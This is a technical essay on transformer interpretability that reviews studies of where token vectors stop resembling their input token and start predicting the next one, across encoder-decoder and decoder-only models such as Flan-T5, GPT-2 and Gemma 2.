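They asked three sizes of Flan-T5, each with 24 encoder layers, for the capitals of all 193 member states of the United Nations. For "What is the capital of Colombia?", the 3-billion-parameter model gave these answers:

| Encoder layer read | Output |
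|---|---|
| Embeddings | What |
| 3 and 8 | What is the capital of Colombia? |
| 12 | The capital of Colombia is Bogotá. |
| 16 | Colombians are a very friendly people. |
| 19 | Buenos Aires |
| 21 | colombia |
| 24 | bogota |

Repeating the question was common in the lower layers of this model. It lasted through many layers of the smallest model, which has 0.78 billion parameters, and was less common in the largest, which has 11.3 billion. The decoder always starts from the same marker, so the word "Colombia" can only have come from the encoder. The encoder's lower layers must therefore hold the input words in a form that the decoder can read. We would expect this if their vectors were still close to the input tokens, but it does not prove that they are, because cross-attention could also read a word from a vector that points in a different direction.

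All three models answered best from a middle layer when the question was capitalised normally, but from the top layer when it was in lower case. Langedijk and colleagues suggest that this is because Flan-T5 splits 188 of the 193 country names into several tokens when they are in lower case, compared with 87 when capitalised. The encoder may have to combine the pieces before it can retrieve the capital city.

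The DecoderLens paper also applies its method to NLLB-600M, a translation model with 12 encoder layers. For translation between English and Italian, French or Dutch, quality rose rapidly about halfway up the encoder. One test sentence was "In late 2017, Siminoff appeared on shopping television channel QVC." Given the output of encoder layer 1, the decoder produced a fluent French sentence about pausing a conversation on television. With layer 4, the translation described the channel being put up for sale, and with layer 5, it described Siminoff appearing on the channel. The translation first included "shopping" at layer 7 and "late" at layer 11. For translation into Xhosa and Zulu, which have much less training data, quality didn't jump in the middle of the encoder.

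These results seem to conflict with the word-translation probe, which could already recover many German words from the embeddings, but Xu and colleagues trained a matrix for each layer, while the decoder in DecoderLens was trained only on the top layer's output. Langedijk and colleagues warn that early layers may hold the same features in another form. Their decoders can also produce plausible text from very little information. In a small model trained on logic problems, the decoder still wrote well-formed answers when given random noise. Nonsense from an early layer therefore suggests that encoder vectors change considerably between the lower and upper layers, even if they remain recognisable as their own tokens, but it doesn't mean that the early layer lacks the information.

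### Do encoders represent and decoders predict?

The usual division of work between encoder and decoder holds for predicting the next output token, since only the decoder's vectors change from representing one output token to representing the next. But the encoder already does much of the translation when it represents the source, and the lower decoder layers mostly gather information that later layers need for the prediction.

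Encoders can also favour likely words over the ones in the input. *Beyond Transcription* (Glazer, Segal-Feldman and colleagues, 2025) tested Whisper, OpenAI's encoder-decoder model for speech recognition, on 700 artificial recordings in which an unexpected word sounds like a more likely one, such as "white lice" for "white rice". Whisper wrote the likelier word in 153 cases. The researchers then replaced the output of individual model components with their output for white noise. Doing this in the encoder restored the spoken word in 130 of the 153 cases, and doing it in the decoder restored it in 126. The encoder had therefore helped to favour the likelier word. Whisper's encoder takes sound as input, though, so its vectors have no input token to stay close to.

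Kim (2026), in *Which State Should Prediction Read?*, came closer to separating the effects of the training target and the attention mask by splitting a decoder-only model into two stacks with separate weights. The state stack processes the text from left to right and has no prediction target of its own. The other stack reads the state stack and predicts the next token.

Kim trained a linear probe to predict the next token from each layer. At the top of the state stacks, the probe's loss was 4.8 to 5.4 nats per token, close to the 5.24 of a bigram model and far above the 3.5 to 3.7 of the prediction stacks. Vectors in a left-to-right stack thus did not become good next-token predictions without training for that task. The state stack also kept information about the previous token up to its top layer, while the prediction stack lost it in its later layers. Kim did not measure how close either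 stack's vectors stay to their input embeddings, and the largest model had only 327 million parameters outside its embeddings.

Dividing the work also improved the predictions. With 92 million such parameters, a version in which every prediction layer reads the top of the state stack reached a loss of 2.801, compared with 2.865 for an ordinary transformer of the same size that used the same amount of compute. The prediction stack normally starts from an embedding of the current token. When Kim replaced this embedding with the same placeholder at every position, the loss rose only to 2.805 in a single run. The prediction stack therefore hardly needs to start from the current token, as long as it can read the state stack, which keeps that token.

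## Where decoder-only models switch from the current token to the next

An ordinary decoder-only model has a single stack, so the vector at each position starts as the embedding of the current token and has to end as a prediction of the next. Two studies found this change at very different depths. In GPT-2, the vectors stop resembling their input tokens after the first layer. In Gemma 2, the current token remains easier to read from the vectors than the next one until about layer 17 of 26.

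Training pushes the final vector towards the next token's output embedding, so the endpoint is the same in both models. *LLM-based Embeddings* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of two sentences, one about a merger and one about a patient's recovery, that both end in "done". The final vectors just before that word may be close together, although the sentences mean different things.

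### GPT-2 leaves its input after one layer

In *interpreting GPT*, nostalgebraist applied the logit lens to the 1.5-billion-parameter GPT-2 as it processed part of the abstract of the GPT-3 paper. From the first layer on, the top-ranked token was almost never the input token. Early layers gave either nonsense or a simple guess about the next token. After "an aut", for example, an early guess was "oreceptor", which later layers replaced with the correct "oregressive". After "model with 175", the early guess was "million" and the final guess was a comma, but the actual next word was "billion".

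nostalgebraist had instead expected the vectors to change gradually from resembling the input to resembling the output, as they should if each layer makes a small change. A decoder-only model also has a fixed number of layers in which to turn each token into the next, so the more layers it spends on vectors that look like the current token, the fewer remain for building the prediction. GPT-2 seemed to settle this trade-off by turning its input into a rough prediction almost at once and then refining it.

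The post's later addendum measured the jump from the input's side and found it smaller. It also showed that GPT-2 preserves some tokens better than others. In a text that repeats the phrase "when people say plasma", the first "plasma" kept a very high rank in the layers above the input. Three commas in the GPT-3 passage had very different ranks, although they start from the same embedding. nostalgebraist guessed that the model preserves rare or surprising tokens so that it can copy them later. But GPT-2 did not preserve "G" and "PT" well at their first appearance in the GPT-3 passage, where the same reasoning should apply. These observations come from a handful of passages.

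The first layer can add hundreds of words of context, whereas an embedding can only support a prediction from one word. One reader of the post suggested this as the reason for the jump, but it can't be the whole reason. Chang and Bergen found that the first layer turned vectors towards the final ones even when they kept only the weights that imitate bigram predictions.

### Gemma 2 keeps its input much longer

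Lys and colleagues found roughly the gradual change that nostalgebraist had expected. They decoded every layer of Gemma-2-2B, which has tied embeddings, on a Wikipedia article about the Fourier transform. The passage contains the words "musical chord into the intensities of its constituent". The table shows the decoded tokens at five positions, with the next token in the text in brackets.

| Layers | "musical" (chord) | "chord" (into) | "the" (intensities) | "intensities" (of) | "its" (constituent) |
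|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–6 | musical | chord | the | intensities, myself | its |
| 7–9 | musical | chord | the | itself | its |
| 10 | musical | chords | the | itself | hash signs |
| 11–13 | musical | itself | various, WithMany, transfieras | itself | hash signs, WebVitals |
| 14–17 | musical | itself | SequentialGroup, various, individual | itself | hash signs, feveral |
| 18–20 | musical | into | individual | itself, of | constituent |
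| 21–26 | instrument | into | various, frequency, frequencies | of | constituent, component |

In layers 0 to 6, nearly every vector decodes to its own input token. The main exceptions in the full example are "into" and "of", which sometimes decode to the start-of-text marker. From layer 7, the vectors stop decoding to their input tokens one by one. The vector for "chord" decodes first to "chords" and then to "itself", while the vector for "its" decodes to hash signs.

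In most of the middle layers, the vectors decode to words that don't fit the sentence or to fragments of program code such as "WithMany". This means only that the vectors are not close to the output embedding of any sensible token. The next tokens start to appear at layer 18, with "into" after "chord" and "constituent" after "its". From layer 21 on, every position decodes to either the next token or a plausible alternative, such as "frequencies" after "the".

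Lys and colleagues then counted top-5 matches over 1,000 Wikipedia sequences. The current token matched more often in the lower layers, and the next token in the upper layers. They place the switch at around layer 17, about two thirds of the way up the stack. The cosines and the projection showed the same transition.

Lys and colleagues report that Llama-3.2-3B and Mistral-7B-v0.3 behave qualitatively like Gemma but make the transition at different depths. They plot the transitions as curves without naming a layer. The Llama result is clearer because Mistral's input and output embeddings are not tied.

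Experiments that delete and swap whole layers also suggest that models turn to specific next tokens late. *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs* (2024) uses them to test how much each layer matters, and proposes that models work in four stages. In the second stage, a model builds features from the context but makes little progress towards predicting the next token. The prediction forms in the third stage. In the fourth, the model sharpens it, partly by removing features it no longer needs. These stages describe what layers contribute, not how close vectors are to embeddings, so they cannot locate the switch in the way that comparisons with embeddings can.

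### Tokens switch at different depths

Layer 17 is an average, and individual tokens in the example are far from it. "Intensities" stops decoding to itself at layer 7, "its" at layer 10 and "the" at layer 11, but "musical" lasts until layer 20. "Musical" then decodes directly to a prediction, whereas "its" spends eight layers decoding to neither itself nor a sensible next token. The three correct predictions in the table all first appear in layers 18 to 20, even though their input tokens stop decoding to themselves at more widely spread layers.

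Part of the variation may come from how easy the next token is to predict. Brunello and colleagues found that in Mistral-7B-Instruct, the probability of the top token rises sharply between the middle and last layers. In their manual trials, this rise tended to come earlier when the next token was more obvious. When they asked the model to reverse the number 13843234, it wrote 43234381 instead of 43234831. The rise came one layer later at the first wrong digit than at the correct digits.

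Even when the next token seems obvious to a reader, a model may not predict it until its late layers. When GPT-2 reached the second "when people say" in nostalgebraist's text, it could have copied "plasma" from the first occurrence, but it predicted "plasma" only in the very last layers.

### Why GPT-2 and Gemma 2 give different answers

The choice of measure explains little of the difference. Lys and colleagues accept a match anywhere in the top five, which is more lenient than counting only the top token. But GPT-2's input tokens often fell to ranks in the hundreds or thousands, so most of them would miss the top five as well. Counting only the top token also doesn't always produce an early departure. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* reports that in BLOOM and OPT-125M, the logit lens's top token was often the input token in more than half the layers.

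Early departure also appears in models other than GPT-2 and in measurements other than the logit lens. In *DenseFormer*, Pagliardini, Mohtashami and colleagues (2024) trained an ordinary 48-layer decoder-only transformer as a baseline for a new design. The cosine between its vectors and their input embeddings dropped very early and stayed low. A low cosine is weaker evidence of departure than a low rank for the input token, because a vector can have a small cosine with its own token's embedding and an even smaller one with every other token's. Still, models seem to differ in how long their vectors stay close to the input.

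Neither weight tying nor the handling of position explains this difference. GPT-2 and Gemma 2 both have tied embeddings, so tying cannot explain why they differ. GPT-2 adds a position vector to each embedding, which moves the vector away from the token before the first layer, while Gemma 2 handles position inside attention. But OPT also adds position at the input, and the current token often remains top-ranked there. The baseline of Pagliardini and colleagues handles position inside attention, yet its vectors move away from the current token early.

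Another candidate is the size of the embedding. Gemma 2 multiplies each input embedding by the square root of the vector's width, which for 2,304 dimensions is 48, and GPT-2 does not. Suppose an embedding has length 1 and the first layer adds a vector of length 2 at right angles to it. The cosine to the embedding falls to

1 / √(1² + 2²) = 0.45

If the model first multiplies the embedding by 48, the same addition leaves the cosine at

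48 / √(48² + 2²) = 0.999

Scaling the embedding hardly changes the first layer's calculation, because the layer reads a normalised copy of the vector. It changes only how large the embedding is relative to what the layers add to the running sum. Gemma 2 also normalises what each step adds, which may prevent the additions from quickly outgrowing a large embedding. But its layers could learn to add longer vectors, so the arithmetic shows only that, at the start of training, scaling favours vectors moving away from their embeddings late.

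Lys and colleagues do not discuss scaling. A late switch doesn't require it, since in their results Llama 3.2 and Mistral both switch late without multiplying their embeddings in this way. Scaling may keep Gemma's vectors near the input for longer, but this is a conjecture until someone trains the same model with and without scaling.

A better-tested explanation of GPT-2's behaviour involves the first feed-forward layer. *Copy Suppression* (2023) reports an experiment on GPT-2 Small, the 12-layer version, that removes the input embedding from the running sum just after this layer has added its output. Over 3,000 web documents, the average loss went from 3.047 to 3.044. If later layers relied on the original embedding to identify the current token, the loss should have risen clearly.

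The first feed-forward layer must therefore write a new vector that serves the same purpose. The paper calls this vector the effective embedding and computes it with attention switched off, so it depends only on the current token. Earlier studies of GPT-2 Small also found that later layers often rely on this output more than on the embedding itself. GPT-2's token vectors can thus move away from their input embeddings in one layer and still identify the token.

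This intervention used GPT-2 Small, a different version from the one nostalgebraist decoded, though the two share a design. It is unknown whether Gemma 2 depends more on the original embedding after its first feed-forward layer. Removing the embedding at the same point in Gemma 2 and measuring the loss would test this directly, but no one appears to have published that experiment. Differences in size and training data between the models could also matter.

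### Weakening the residual path

Lys and colleagues regard the late switch as a sign of a structural misalignment between the residual path and the training target. Pagliardini and colleagues had described the same conflict in 2024. If remnants of the current token interfere with the prediction, weakening the residual path should improve it.

To test this, Lys and colleagues multiplied the residual path by a number α at one layer:

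hₗ = α hₗ₋₁ + Fₗ(normalise(hₗ₋₁))

Fₗ stands for everything the layer computes. With α = 1, this is the ordinary update, and with α = 0, the layer's output replaces the vector entirely. Setting α to 0 made training worse because the residual path also carries the training signal back to earlier layers. The value of α was therefore kept above 0.

They trained GPT-2-style models with 12 layers and about 150 million parameters on 10 billion tokens of educational web text. In one set of runs, they weakened the path at a single layer, trying each of the 12 in turn. Only weakening it at the first layer consistently improved validation loss. In another version, the model learned where to weaken the path. It started with equal weights on all layers and ended with nearly all the weight on the last one, which had been the second-best layer in the single-layer runs. The learned version did better than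 weakening the path only at that layer by a fixed amount.

| Test text | Score of the ordinary model | Change with a fixed cut | Change with the learned cut |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wikitext | 28.46 | +0.16 | +0.29 |
| LAMBADA | 32.99 | +0.39 | +0.53 |
| OpenWebText | 34.74 | +0.10 | +0.76 |
| FineWeb-Edu | 38.87 | +0.11 | +0.32 |

Lys and colleagues do not name the metric for these scores, but they describe the learned cut as matching or surpassing the baseline's accuracy. The numbers are therefore probably percentages of correctly predicted tokens. If they were perplexities, for which lower is better, both cuts would have made the model worse.

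If the figures are accuracies, all the gains are below one percentage point. The scores improve on all four texts, which is mildly encouraging. But Lys and colleagues don't report repeated runs with different random starts, and they don't give the value of α or the layer of the fixed cut in the table. They also write that weakening the path reduces the misalignment, but they give no measurement.

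The position of the best cut is a bigger problem for the paper's explanation. If the cut helps by removing the current token once the model no longer needs it, the best place should be near the switch or above it. Instead, it is the first layer, which is the furthest from a late switch. The paper concludes that fixed cuts can help when they come late in the network, which fits the theory better than it fits the layer-by-layer results.

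This result has two likely explanations, though neither has been tested directly in these models. The first is that Lys and colleagues located the switch in Gemma 2, Llama and Mistral but made the cuts in GPT-2-style models. If the GPT-2-style models behave like GPT-2, their first layer already replaces the embedding with a new vector for the same token. The original embedding is then largely redundant, so weakening it right away does little harm and may help. This would fit the finding that removing the embedding from GPT-2 Small slightly lowers the loss.

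The other reason is that α weakens everything in the running sum. Before the first layer, the sum contains only the token's embedding and its position vector. Before the last layer, it also contains most of the prediction and the information that eleven layers have added from the context. Suppose the vector at "is" has become e + u, where e is the embedding and u points towards the next token, "good". Halving it gives ½e + ½u, which gives the new layer's output more relative weight but leaves the current token as strong relative to the next one as before.

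Normalisation makes this clearer. Rescaling a whole vector doesn't change its normalised version, so for any positive α,

normalise(αh + F) = normalise(h + F/α)

Halving the residual path at the last layer therefore has the same effect on the prediction as doubling that layer's output. An ordinary model could learn nearly the same thing with larger weights, which suggests that any benefit comes from easier training rather than from a capacity that the residual path had blocked.

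The residual path makes keeping the current token the default, and Lys and colleagues are right that training has to work against it, but the architecture allows a layer to subtract the embedding. "Structural misalignment" fairly describes the mismatch between where each vector starts and where it must end. However, the attenuation results are too small and too hard to interpret to show that this mismatch harms a trained model much.

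### Designs that can remove the embedding separately

A better test would let the model weaken the input embedding without weakening everything else. DenseFormer, the design that Pagliardini and colleagues proposed, allows this. After each layer, it computes a weighted sum of that layer's output, the outputs of all earlier layers and the input embedding:

yₗ = wₗ₀ e + wₗ₁ x₁ + … + wₗₗ xₗ

Here x₁ to xₗ are the layers' outputs, and the next layer reads yₗ. The weights are learned numbers that are the same for every token and can be negative. Training starts with a weight of 1 on the latest output and 0 on the rest, so the model is initially an ordinary transformer.

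In models with 48 and 72 layers, the learned weights on the input embedding were large, positive in earlier layers and negative in later ones, so the model first added the current token back in and later subtracted it. The cosine similarity between its token vectors and their input embeddings therefore stayed high in the early layers and dropped considerably towards the end, while in the ordinary transformer it dropped almost immediately. Pagliardini and colleagues suggest that the late drop marks the point where the model switches from processing the current token to building the next.

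Both models have the same training objective and differ only in whether later layers can directly access the embedding and the outputs of all earlier layers. In the model where later layers had this access and could subtract the embedding, token vectors stayed near it for more layers. The next-token objective therefore does not determine the layer at which a vector moves away from its own token.

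The gains in prediction are harder to attribute. Pagliardini and colleagues report perplexity, which is e raised to the average loss per token.

| Model with 48 layers | Perplexity |
|---|---|
| Ordinary transformer | 18.61 |
| With a learned scale on every residual connection | 18.45 |
| With one weighted sum, after the last layer | 18.33 |
| DenseFormer, with a weighted sum after every layer | 17.84 |

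DenseFormer did about as well as an ordinary transformer with 72 layers, which reached 17.82. Learning how strongly to pass on the residual path, which is close to what Lys and colleagues tried, produced about a fifth of DenseFormer's improvement. A single weighted sum after the last layer, which could subtract the embedding just before the prediction, produced a little over a third. But that sum also includes the outputs of all the other layers, so its share of the improvement may have little to do with the current token.

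*Hyper-Connections* (2024), from researchers at ByteDance, reaches a similar result with a different method. It replaces the single token vector with several parallel copies. Each layer takes a learned mixture of the copies as input and adds its output to them with learned weights, and the model sums the copies before making its prediction. The weights can also depend on the token.

The researchers trained a version of OLMo-1B with four copies on 500 billion tokens and traced how much each earlier output contributed to each later layer. The input embedding contributed to the input of most layers but was almost absent from the final sum. The model stored some long-lasting contributions with a positive sign in one copy and a negative sign in another, so layers could read them from either copy, but they cancelled when the model summed the copies. For example, if e is the current token's embedding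 and two copies hold e + u and −e + v, both contain e, but their sum is u + v.

The hyper-connections paper concludes that keeping the input embedding in the output usually harms next-token prediction, especially with tied embeddings such as OLMo-1B's. Consistent with this, Lopardo and colleagues found that the early vectors of an ordinary tied OLMo-1B were harder to turn into the final prediction than those of an untied version, and that the gap narrowed only gradually over the layers. The hyper-connections analysis covers only tied OLMo-1B models, so it doesn't show whether an untied model would remove the embedding as thoroughly.

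On one set of validation texts, hyper-connections lowered the loss only with two or more copies. The ordinary model had a loss of 2.811, compared with 2.819 for one copy, 2.802 for two, 2.781 for four and 2.778 for eight. A single copy cannot keep the embedding available to later layers and also drop it from the output, because any scaling applies to all earlier contributions together. The α of Lys and colleagues has the same limit. As with DenseFormer, though, extra copies improve access to every earlier layer, so the lower loss does not isolate the harm done by the input embedding.

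Across these designs, models with learned weights use the current token's embedding through much of the stack and remove it near the end, a pattern the fixed cuts left unclear. The learned cut of Lys and colleagues also settled on the last layer, although its effect there was less selective.

Ordinary transformers may have their own way of doing this. *Copy Suppression* describes an attention head near the top of GPT-2 Small that lowers the scores of tokens it attends to. When the head gave a token more than 10% of its attention, that token was among the ten it suppressed most 78% of the time. The paper considers three explanations for why the head formed. One is that tied embeddings would otherwise lead the model to repeat the current token. This fits the finding that the head mostly doesn't suppress common function words such as "of" and "the", whose short embeddings would raise their own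 scores only slightly. The finding fits the other two explanations equally well, which are that the head makes the model less overconfident and that it stops the model from copying words from earlier in the text.

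## Why moving away from an embedding is not the same as forgetting the token

At layer 10 of Gemma 2, the vector for "its" stops decoding to "its". The vector has changed direction, but the model may still encode which word it read. The vector's direction, the information about the token's identity and the model's prediction can change separately.

Suppose the embedding of "is" is (1, 0, 0) and that of "good" is (0, 1, 0). A layer then turns the vector for "is" into (0, 0, 1) and the vector for "was" into (0, 0, −1). Both now have a cosine of 0 with the embeddings of "is" and "good", yet the sign of the third number still identifies the input token. A later layer could turn them into (0, 1, 0.1) and (0, 1, −0.1). Each then has a cosine of 0.995 with "good", and the sign of the third number still distinguishes "is" from "was".

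The crossover around layer 17 of Gemma 2 therefore describes the direction of token vectors, while the 2019 mutual-information curves describe token identity, so neither result can replace the other.

### Reading a prediction before the vector points to it

The logit lens finds a prediction only if a vector already points towards the right output embedding. A trained lens first applies a linear correction, learned separately for each layer:

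h̃ₗ = (I + Aₗ) hₗ + bₗ

probabilities = softmax(normalise(h̃ₗ) · U)

Here I is the identity matrix, which leaves a vector unchanged, while Aₗ is a learned matrix and bₗ is a learned vector. If Aₗ and bₗ are zero, this is the ordinary logit lens. Training keeps the model frozen and adjusts Aₗ and bₗ to minimise the KL divergence between the model's final prediction and the lens's, so the lens learns to match the model's prediction even when that prediction is wrong.

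In *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models*, Lombardo, Trimigno and Cagnoni (2026) trained such lenses on 226 million tokens for eight Qwen2.5 and OLMo 2 models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. They counted how often the lens's top token was the model's final prediction. At the first layer, this happened at about 20% of positions according to the paper's introduction, and at 28% to 33% according to its detailed results. The final prediction was in the lens's top five about twice as often. The logit lens almost never found the final prediction until the last part of the stack.

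They also compared the directions on which each layer's matrix Aₗ acts most strongly with those of the next layer. This similarity rises, stays nearly level and then falls, and they use this pattern to divide the stack into three phases.

| Phase | Average share of depth | Trained lens matches final prediction | Logit lens matches final prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seeding Multiplexing | 19.8% | 20% rising to 35% | About 1% |
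| Hoisting Overriding | 59.0% | Rising to about 56% | 3–10% |
| Focal Convergence | 21.2% | Still rising | 30–50% |

Lombardo and colleagues propose that the early layers add several candidates for the next token, the middle layers raise one above the others, and the last layers write that candidate in the direction of its output embedding. Deeper models had a longer middle phase, while the early and final phases took up a similar number of layers in small and large models.

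The boundaries between the phases are less certain than the percentages make them look, because the procedure finds one bend in each half of the stack and so would divide almost any curve into three. Curves with a single peak fit the data well, with an R² of at least 0.75 and mostly above 0.9. But the account of what each phase does is based on correlations, because the researchers did not intervene in the models to test it.

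### What a trained lens can add

A match at the first layer doesn't necessarily mean the model has begun to predict. In the earlier example, a feed-forward neuron turned the embedding of "Barack" into that of "Obama". A lens can make the same conversion even if the layer has done nothing, because it has learned from its training data which token tends to follow "Barack".

Some of the 20% could come from such pairs. The word-translation probe had the same weakness, since it recovered some German words even from a random encoder. Kim used a bigram model as a baseline for next-token probes. Lombardo and colleagues compare their lens with the logit lens, which is not trained. A stricter baseline would be a lens trained on the bare input embeddings, and only matches above that baseline's rate would be attributed to the first layer.

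The later rise to 56% is better evidence about the model. Every layer's lens has the same form and training data, so the improvement must come from the vectors. Training a lens also doesn't guarantee better results. *LatentLens* (2026) trained the same kind of lens on the vectors that language models hold for parts of an image. Compared with the logit lens, the share of vectors with an interpretable result was 1.8 percentage points higher in one model and slightly lower in three others.

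In 12-layer models of the GPT-2 type, the last layers mostly add the answer as new content, so a successful linear correction does not show that the middle layers hold a finished prediction that only needs rotating. *Off-Axis, On Purpose* (Oskin, 2026) found that the best single rotation accounted for only 38% of the change in the vectors between layers 8 and 11. The vectors' length also grew by a factor of 1.74, which a rotation cannot cause. These figures are averages over five models, because four of the nine training runs failed to produce a usable one.

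### Comparing a vector with its own final state

Direction can also be measured without token embeddings. Mudarisov, Burtsev and State (2026), in *The Geometry of Inference in Transformer Residual Streams*, compared the vector at each layer with the final vector. They did this at the last position of 1,024 passages of 256 tokens each, using six models from the Gemma, Qwen2.5, Mistral and Llama 3 families.

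A final vector from any of the other 1,023 passages counted as a competitor if it was closer to the current vector than the current vector's own final state was. From the first layer on, vectors were on average closer to their own final state than to the average alternative. But many competitors remained, and by Euclidean distance five of the models had hundreds of them through much of the stack.

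Some early preference is built in, because the final state is the sum of the current vector and everything later layers add. The preference could also come from the current token alone. To test this, Mudarisov and colleagues collected 40 passages for each of 50 common last tokens and compared each vector only with passages ending in the same token. The average preference remained at the first layer in all six models but was weaker. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, 36.4% of the same-token alternatives were competitors by cosine, compared with 5.8% of alternatives ending in a different token. In Gemma-7B, the figures were 25.3% and 5.9%.

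Final vectors therefore have something in common when they come from the same input token. This could be because they keep some information about the token, or because the same token often leads to similar predictions.

Another control removed the direction of the current token's embedding. With e for that embedding scaled to length 1, the new vector is

h′ = h − (h·e) e

With the embedding's direction removed from both the current vector and its final state, the preference measured by cosine was still positive at the first layer in all six models. By Euclidean distance, it appeared later in three of them, and only at layer 13 in Qwen2.5-7B. The remaining preference must come from something outside that direction. It could be context, but it could also be the current token's identity, since a model can store that in other directions.

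### Better direction at the same distance

In the middle layers of Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B, vectors turned towards their final states while their Euclidean distance from them hardly changed. This is possible because distance depends on both length and direction. Let y be the final state, s the length of h divided by the length of y, and c the cosine between them. Then

|h − y|² / |y|² = s² + 1 − 2sc

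If the cosine c between a vector and its input embedding is 0.1, and the vector's length s is 0.2 times the embedding's, the squared distance between them, in units of the embedding's squared length, is 0.04 + 1 − 0.04 = 1. If c rises to 0.4 and s to 0.8, the squared distance is 0.64 + 1 − 0.64 = 1. The distance is unchanged even though the cosine has quadrupled, so a flat distance curve doesn't show that a vector has stopped changing direction.

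Ranks can mislead in the opposite way, because a small turn can change them abruptly. Suppose the alternatives' directions are spread evenly in a space of 4,096 dimensions. In the simplified model that Mudarisov and colleagues use, the share of alternatives closer in direction than the vector's own final state is then approximately

1 − Φ(64c)

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution and 64 is the square root of 4,096. At a cosine of 0.01, about 26% of the alternatives are closer, or 267 of 1,023. At 0.05, the expected number is less than one. Real final vectors are not spread evenly, and this assumption predicted the counts worst in five of the six models. The principle still matters for top-5 match rates, which can jump at one layer even if the vectors turn steadily.

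Token vectors also don't move in a straight line from one token to another. If they moved straight towards their final states, no new competitors could appear, and a passage that had stopped being a competitor could never become one again. Measured by cosine, however, new competitors did appear, even across layers where the total number of competitors fell.

### Different prompts almost surely give different vectors

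A vector can turn far from its token's embedding and still differ from every other token's vector. *Language Models Are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues, 2026) proves a strong version of this for decoder-only models. If the weights start at random values from a continuous distribution and training takes a finite number of ordinary gradient steps, then with probability one the function from a prompt to the final vector at its last position is injective, meaning that different prompts always give different vectors. The final vector therefore determines the entire prompt, including the current token.

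The proof starts with two different prompts, s and s′. With θ for the model's weights and r for the final vector, define

g(θ) = |r(s; θ) − r(s′; θ)|²

The two prompts collide when g is zero. If all the model's components are real-analytic, a strict form of smoothness, g is either zero for every choice of weights or zero only on a set of weights with no volume. The first case is impossible because some choice of weights always separates the prompts. For example, the weights can make one attention head attend almost entirely to the first position where the prompts differ.

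A model with a single weight θ shows why collisions then have probability zero. If the model maps one prompt to θ and the other to θ², the two collide only when θ is 0 or 1, and a weight drawn from a continuous distribution has zero probability of being exactly 0 or 1. Training preserves this result because a gradient step can distort a region of possible weights but cannot shrink it to zero volume.

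Two tokens with identical embeddings would produce collisions, though random starting weights make identical embeddings practically impossible. The proof also requires smooth activation functions, so it doesn't cover the original transformer's feed-forward network, which sets negative values to zero. It concerns decoder-only models, so it doesn't establish how much information about the input tokens an encoder keeps.

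Nikolaou and colleagues also searched for collisions in trained models. They compared 100,000 prompts, or about 5 billion pairs, and found none at any layer they tested. In Llama-3.1-8B, the smallest distance between two prompts' vectors was 0.001 at the first layer, 0.129 in the middle and 0.620 at the last. Vectors also grow longer with depth, so these distances don't show that later layers separate prompts better.

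### Recoverable, readable and used

The theorem is compatible with the falling mutual-information curves because the two treat small differences between vectors differently. Under the theorem, any difference counts. The 2019 estimate sorted vectors into 10,000 clusters, so it missed differences between vectors in the same cluster. Because the theorem also applies to a model with random weights, it cannot explain why one training objective preserves the token better than another.

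Even a large difference between two tokens' vectors may be hard to use. Suppose that, depending on the context, the vector for "is" is (0, 0) or (1, 1) and the vector for "was" is (0, 1) or (1, 0). All four vectors differ, so the token is recoverable. But no weighted sum of the two numbers is above a threshold for one word and below it for the other, so the token is not linearly readable. Attention computes its queries, keys and values with linear maps, so it cannot directly read a token stored this way. A feed-forward layer would first have to convert the vector into a linearly readable form.

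SIPIT, the algorithm from the injectivity paper, recovers the input tokens from the vectors at every position of one layer. Working from left to right, it tries possible tokens after the text it has already recovered, runs the model, and keeps the token whose vector matches. On 100 prompts of 20 tokens each, it recovered every token from GPT-2 Small in an average of 28 seconds per prompt. But it needs the model's weights, the vectors at all positions and many runs of the model. Nikolaou and colleagues leave efficient recovery from only the last vector as an open problem. *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* (2026) notes that injectivity guarantees a single correct answer, but the difficulty is in computing it.

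Prediction has a similar limit. *Toward a Theoretical Understanding of Transformer Attention* (2026) notes that later layers can only move existing information about the next token to the right position and make it easier to extract. For both the current token and the next, depth mainly changes how easily the model can access the information.

A linear probe may find the token in a direction that no later layer uses, so its success doesn't prove that the model uses that information. Showing this requires changing or removing the information and measuring the effect. For example, when researchers removed the original embedding from GPT-2 Small after the first feed-forward layer, the loss hardly changed, so later layers evidently did not need the token in that form.

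### How long the current token stays readable

In *On the Persistent Effects of Lexicality in Large Language Models*, Rizwan, Haider and colleagues (2026) trained a linear probe at each layer to identify the current input token. They tested Llama 3.2 and Gemma 3, before and after instruction training, and two models specialised for text similarity. The probe multiplies the token vector by a learned matrix, adds a learned vector, and compares the result with all the input embeddings by cosine similarity. The matrix starts as the identity, and a weak penalty discourages large departures from it.

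The token was easy to read in the earliest layers and hardest to read in roughly the middle half of the stack. Readability partly recovered in later layers, then fell again near the end. In the 2019 next-token model, by contrast, the estimated information about the current token fell steadily. The recent models are much larger and were measured differently, so the comparison doesn't show which of these differences matters.

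The dip in the middle layers may exaggerate how much information about the token the vectors have lost. Each probe's matrix has millions of weights, but it learned from at most about 150,000 examples (3,000 sequences of 50 tokens). If the middle layers need a more complicated correction than the others, a probe with this little data could miss part of it. The recovery in later layers also suggests that some information about the token was still present in the middle layers in a form the probe could not decode, although attention could have brought some of it back from other positions.

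In the middle layers, where individual tokens were hardest to read, the choice of words still affected the vectors. Rizwan and colleagues compared a sentence such as "A motorcycle is parked inside of a building" with a paraphrase in different words and with a nearly identical sentence in which the motorcycle is outside. A model passed if the original and the paraphrase were closer to each other than either was to the third sentence. Failures occurred throughout the stack, most often in those middle layers. The test used either the average of each sentence's token vectors or the vector of its last token, so shared word order may contribute to the failures as well as shared tokens.

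### Serving later positions

A token vector in a decoder-only model also has to supply keys and values to later positions. The current token can matter for this long after the vector has started to predict the next one. Monea, Godey and colleagues (2026), in *The State-Prediction Separation Hypothesis*, show how both jobs enter the training signal. If ℓᵢ is the loss for the prediction made at position i, the gradient that passes through the computation at that position is proportional to

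∇ℓᵢ + (∇ℓᵢ₊₁ + ∇ℓᵢ₊₂ + …)

The first term improves the position's own prediction. The terms in brackets improve later predictions that depend on this position through attention. In a text about music, the vector at "chord" has to help predict "into", but a prediction hundreds of tokens later may also depend on "chord" having occurred there.

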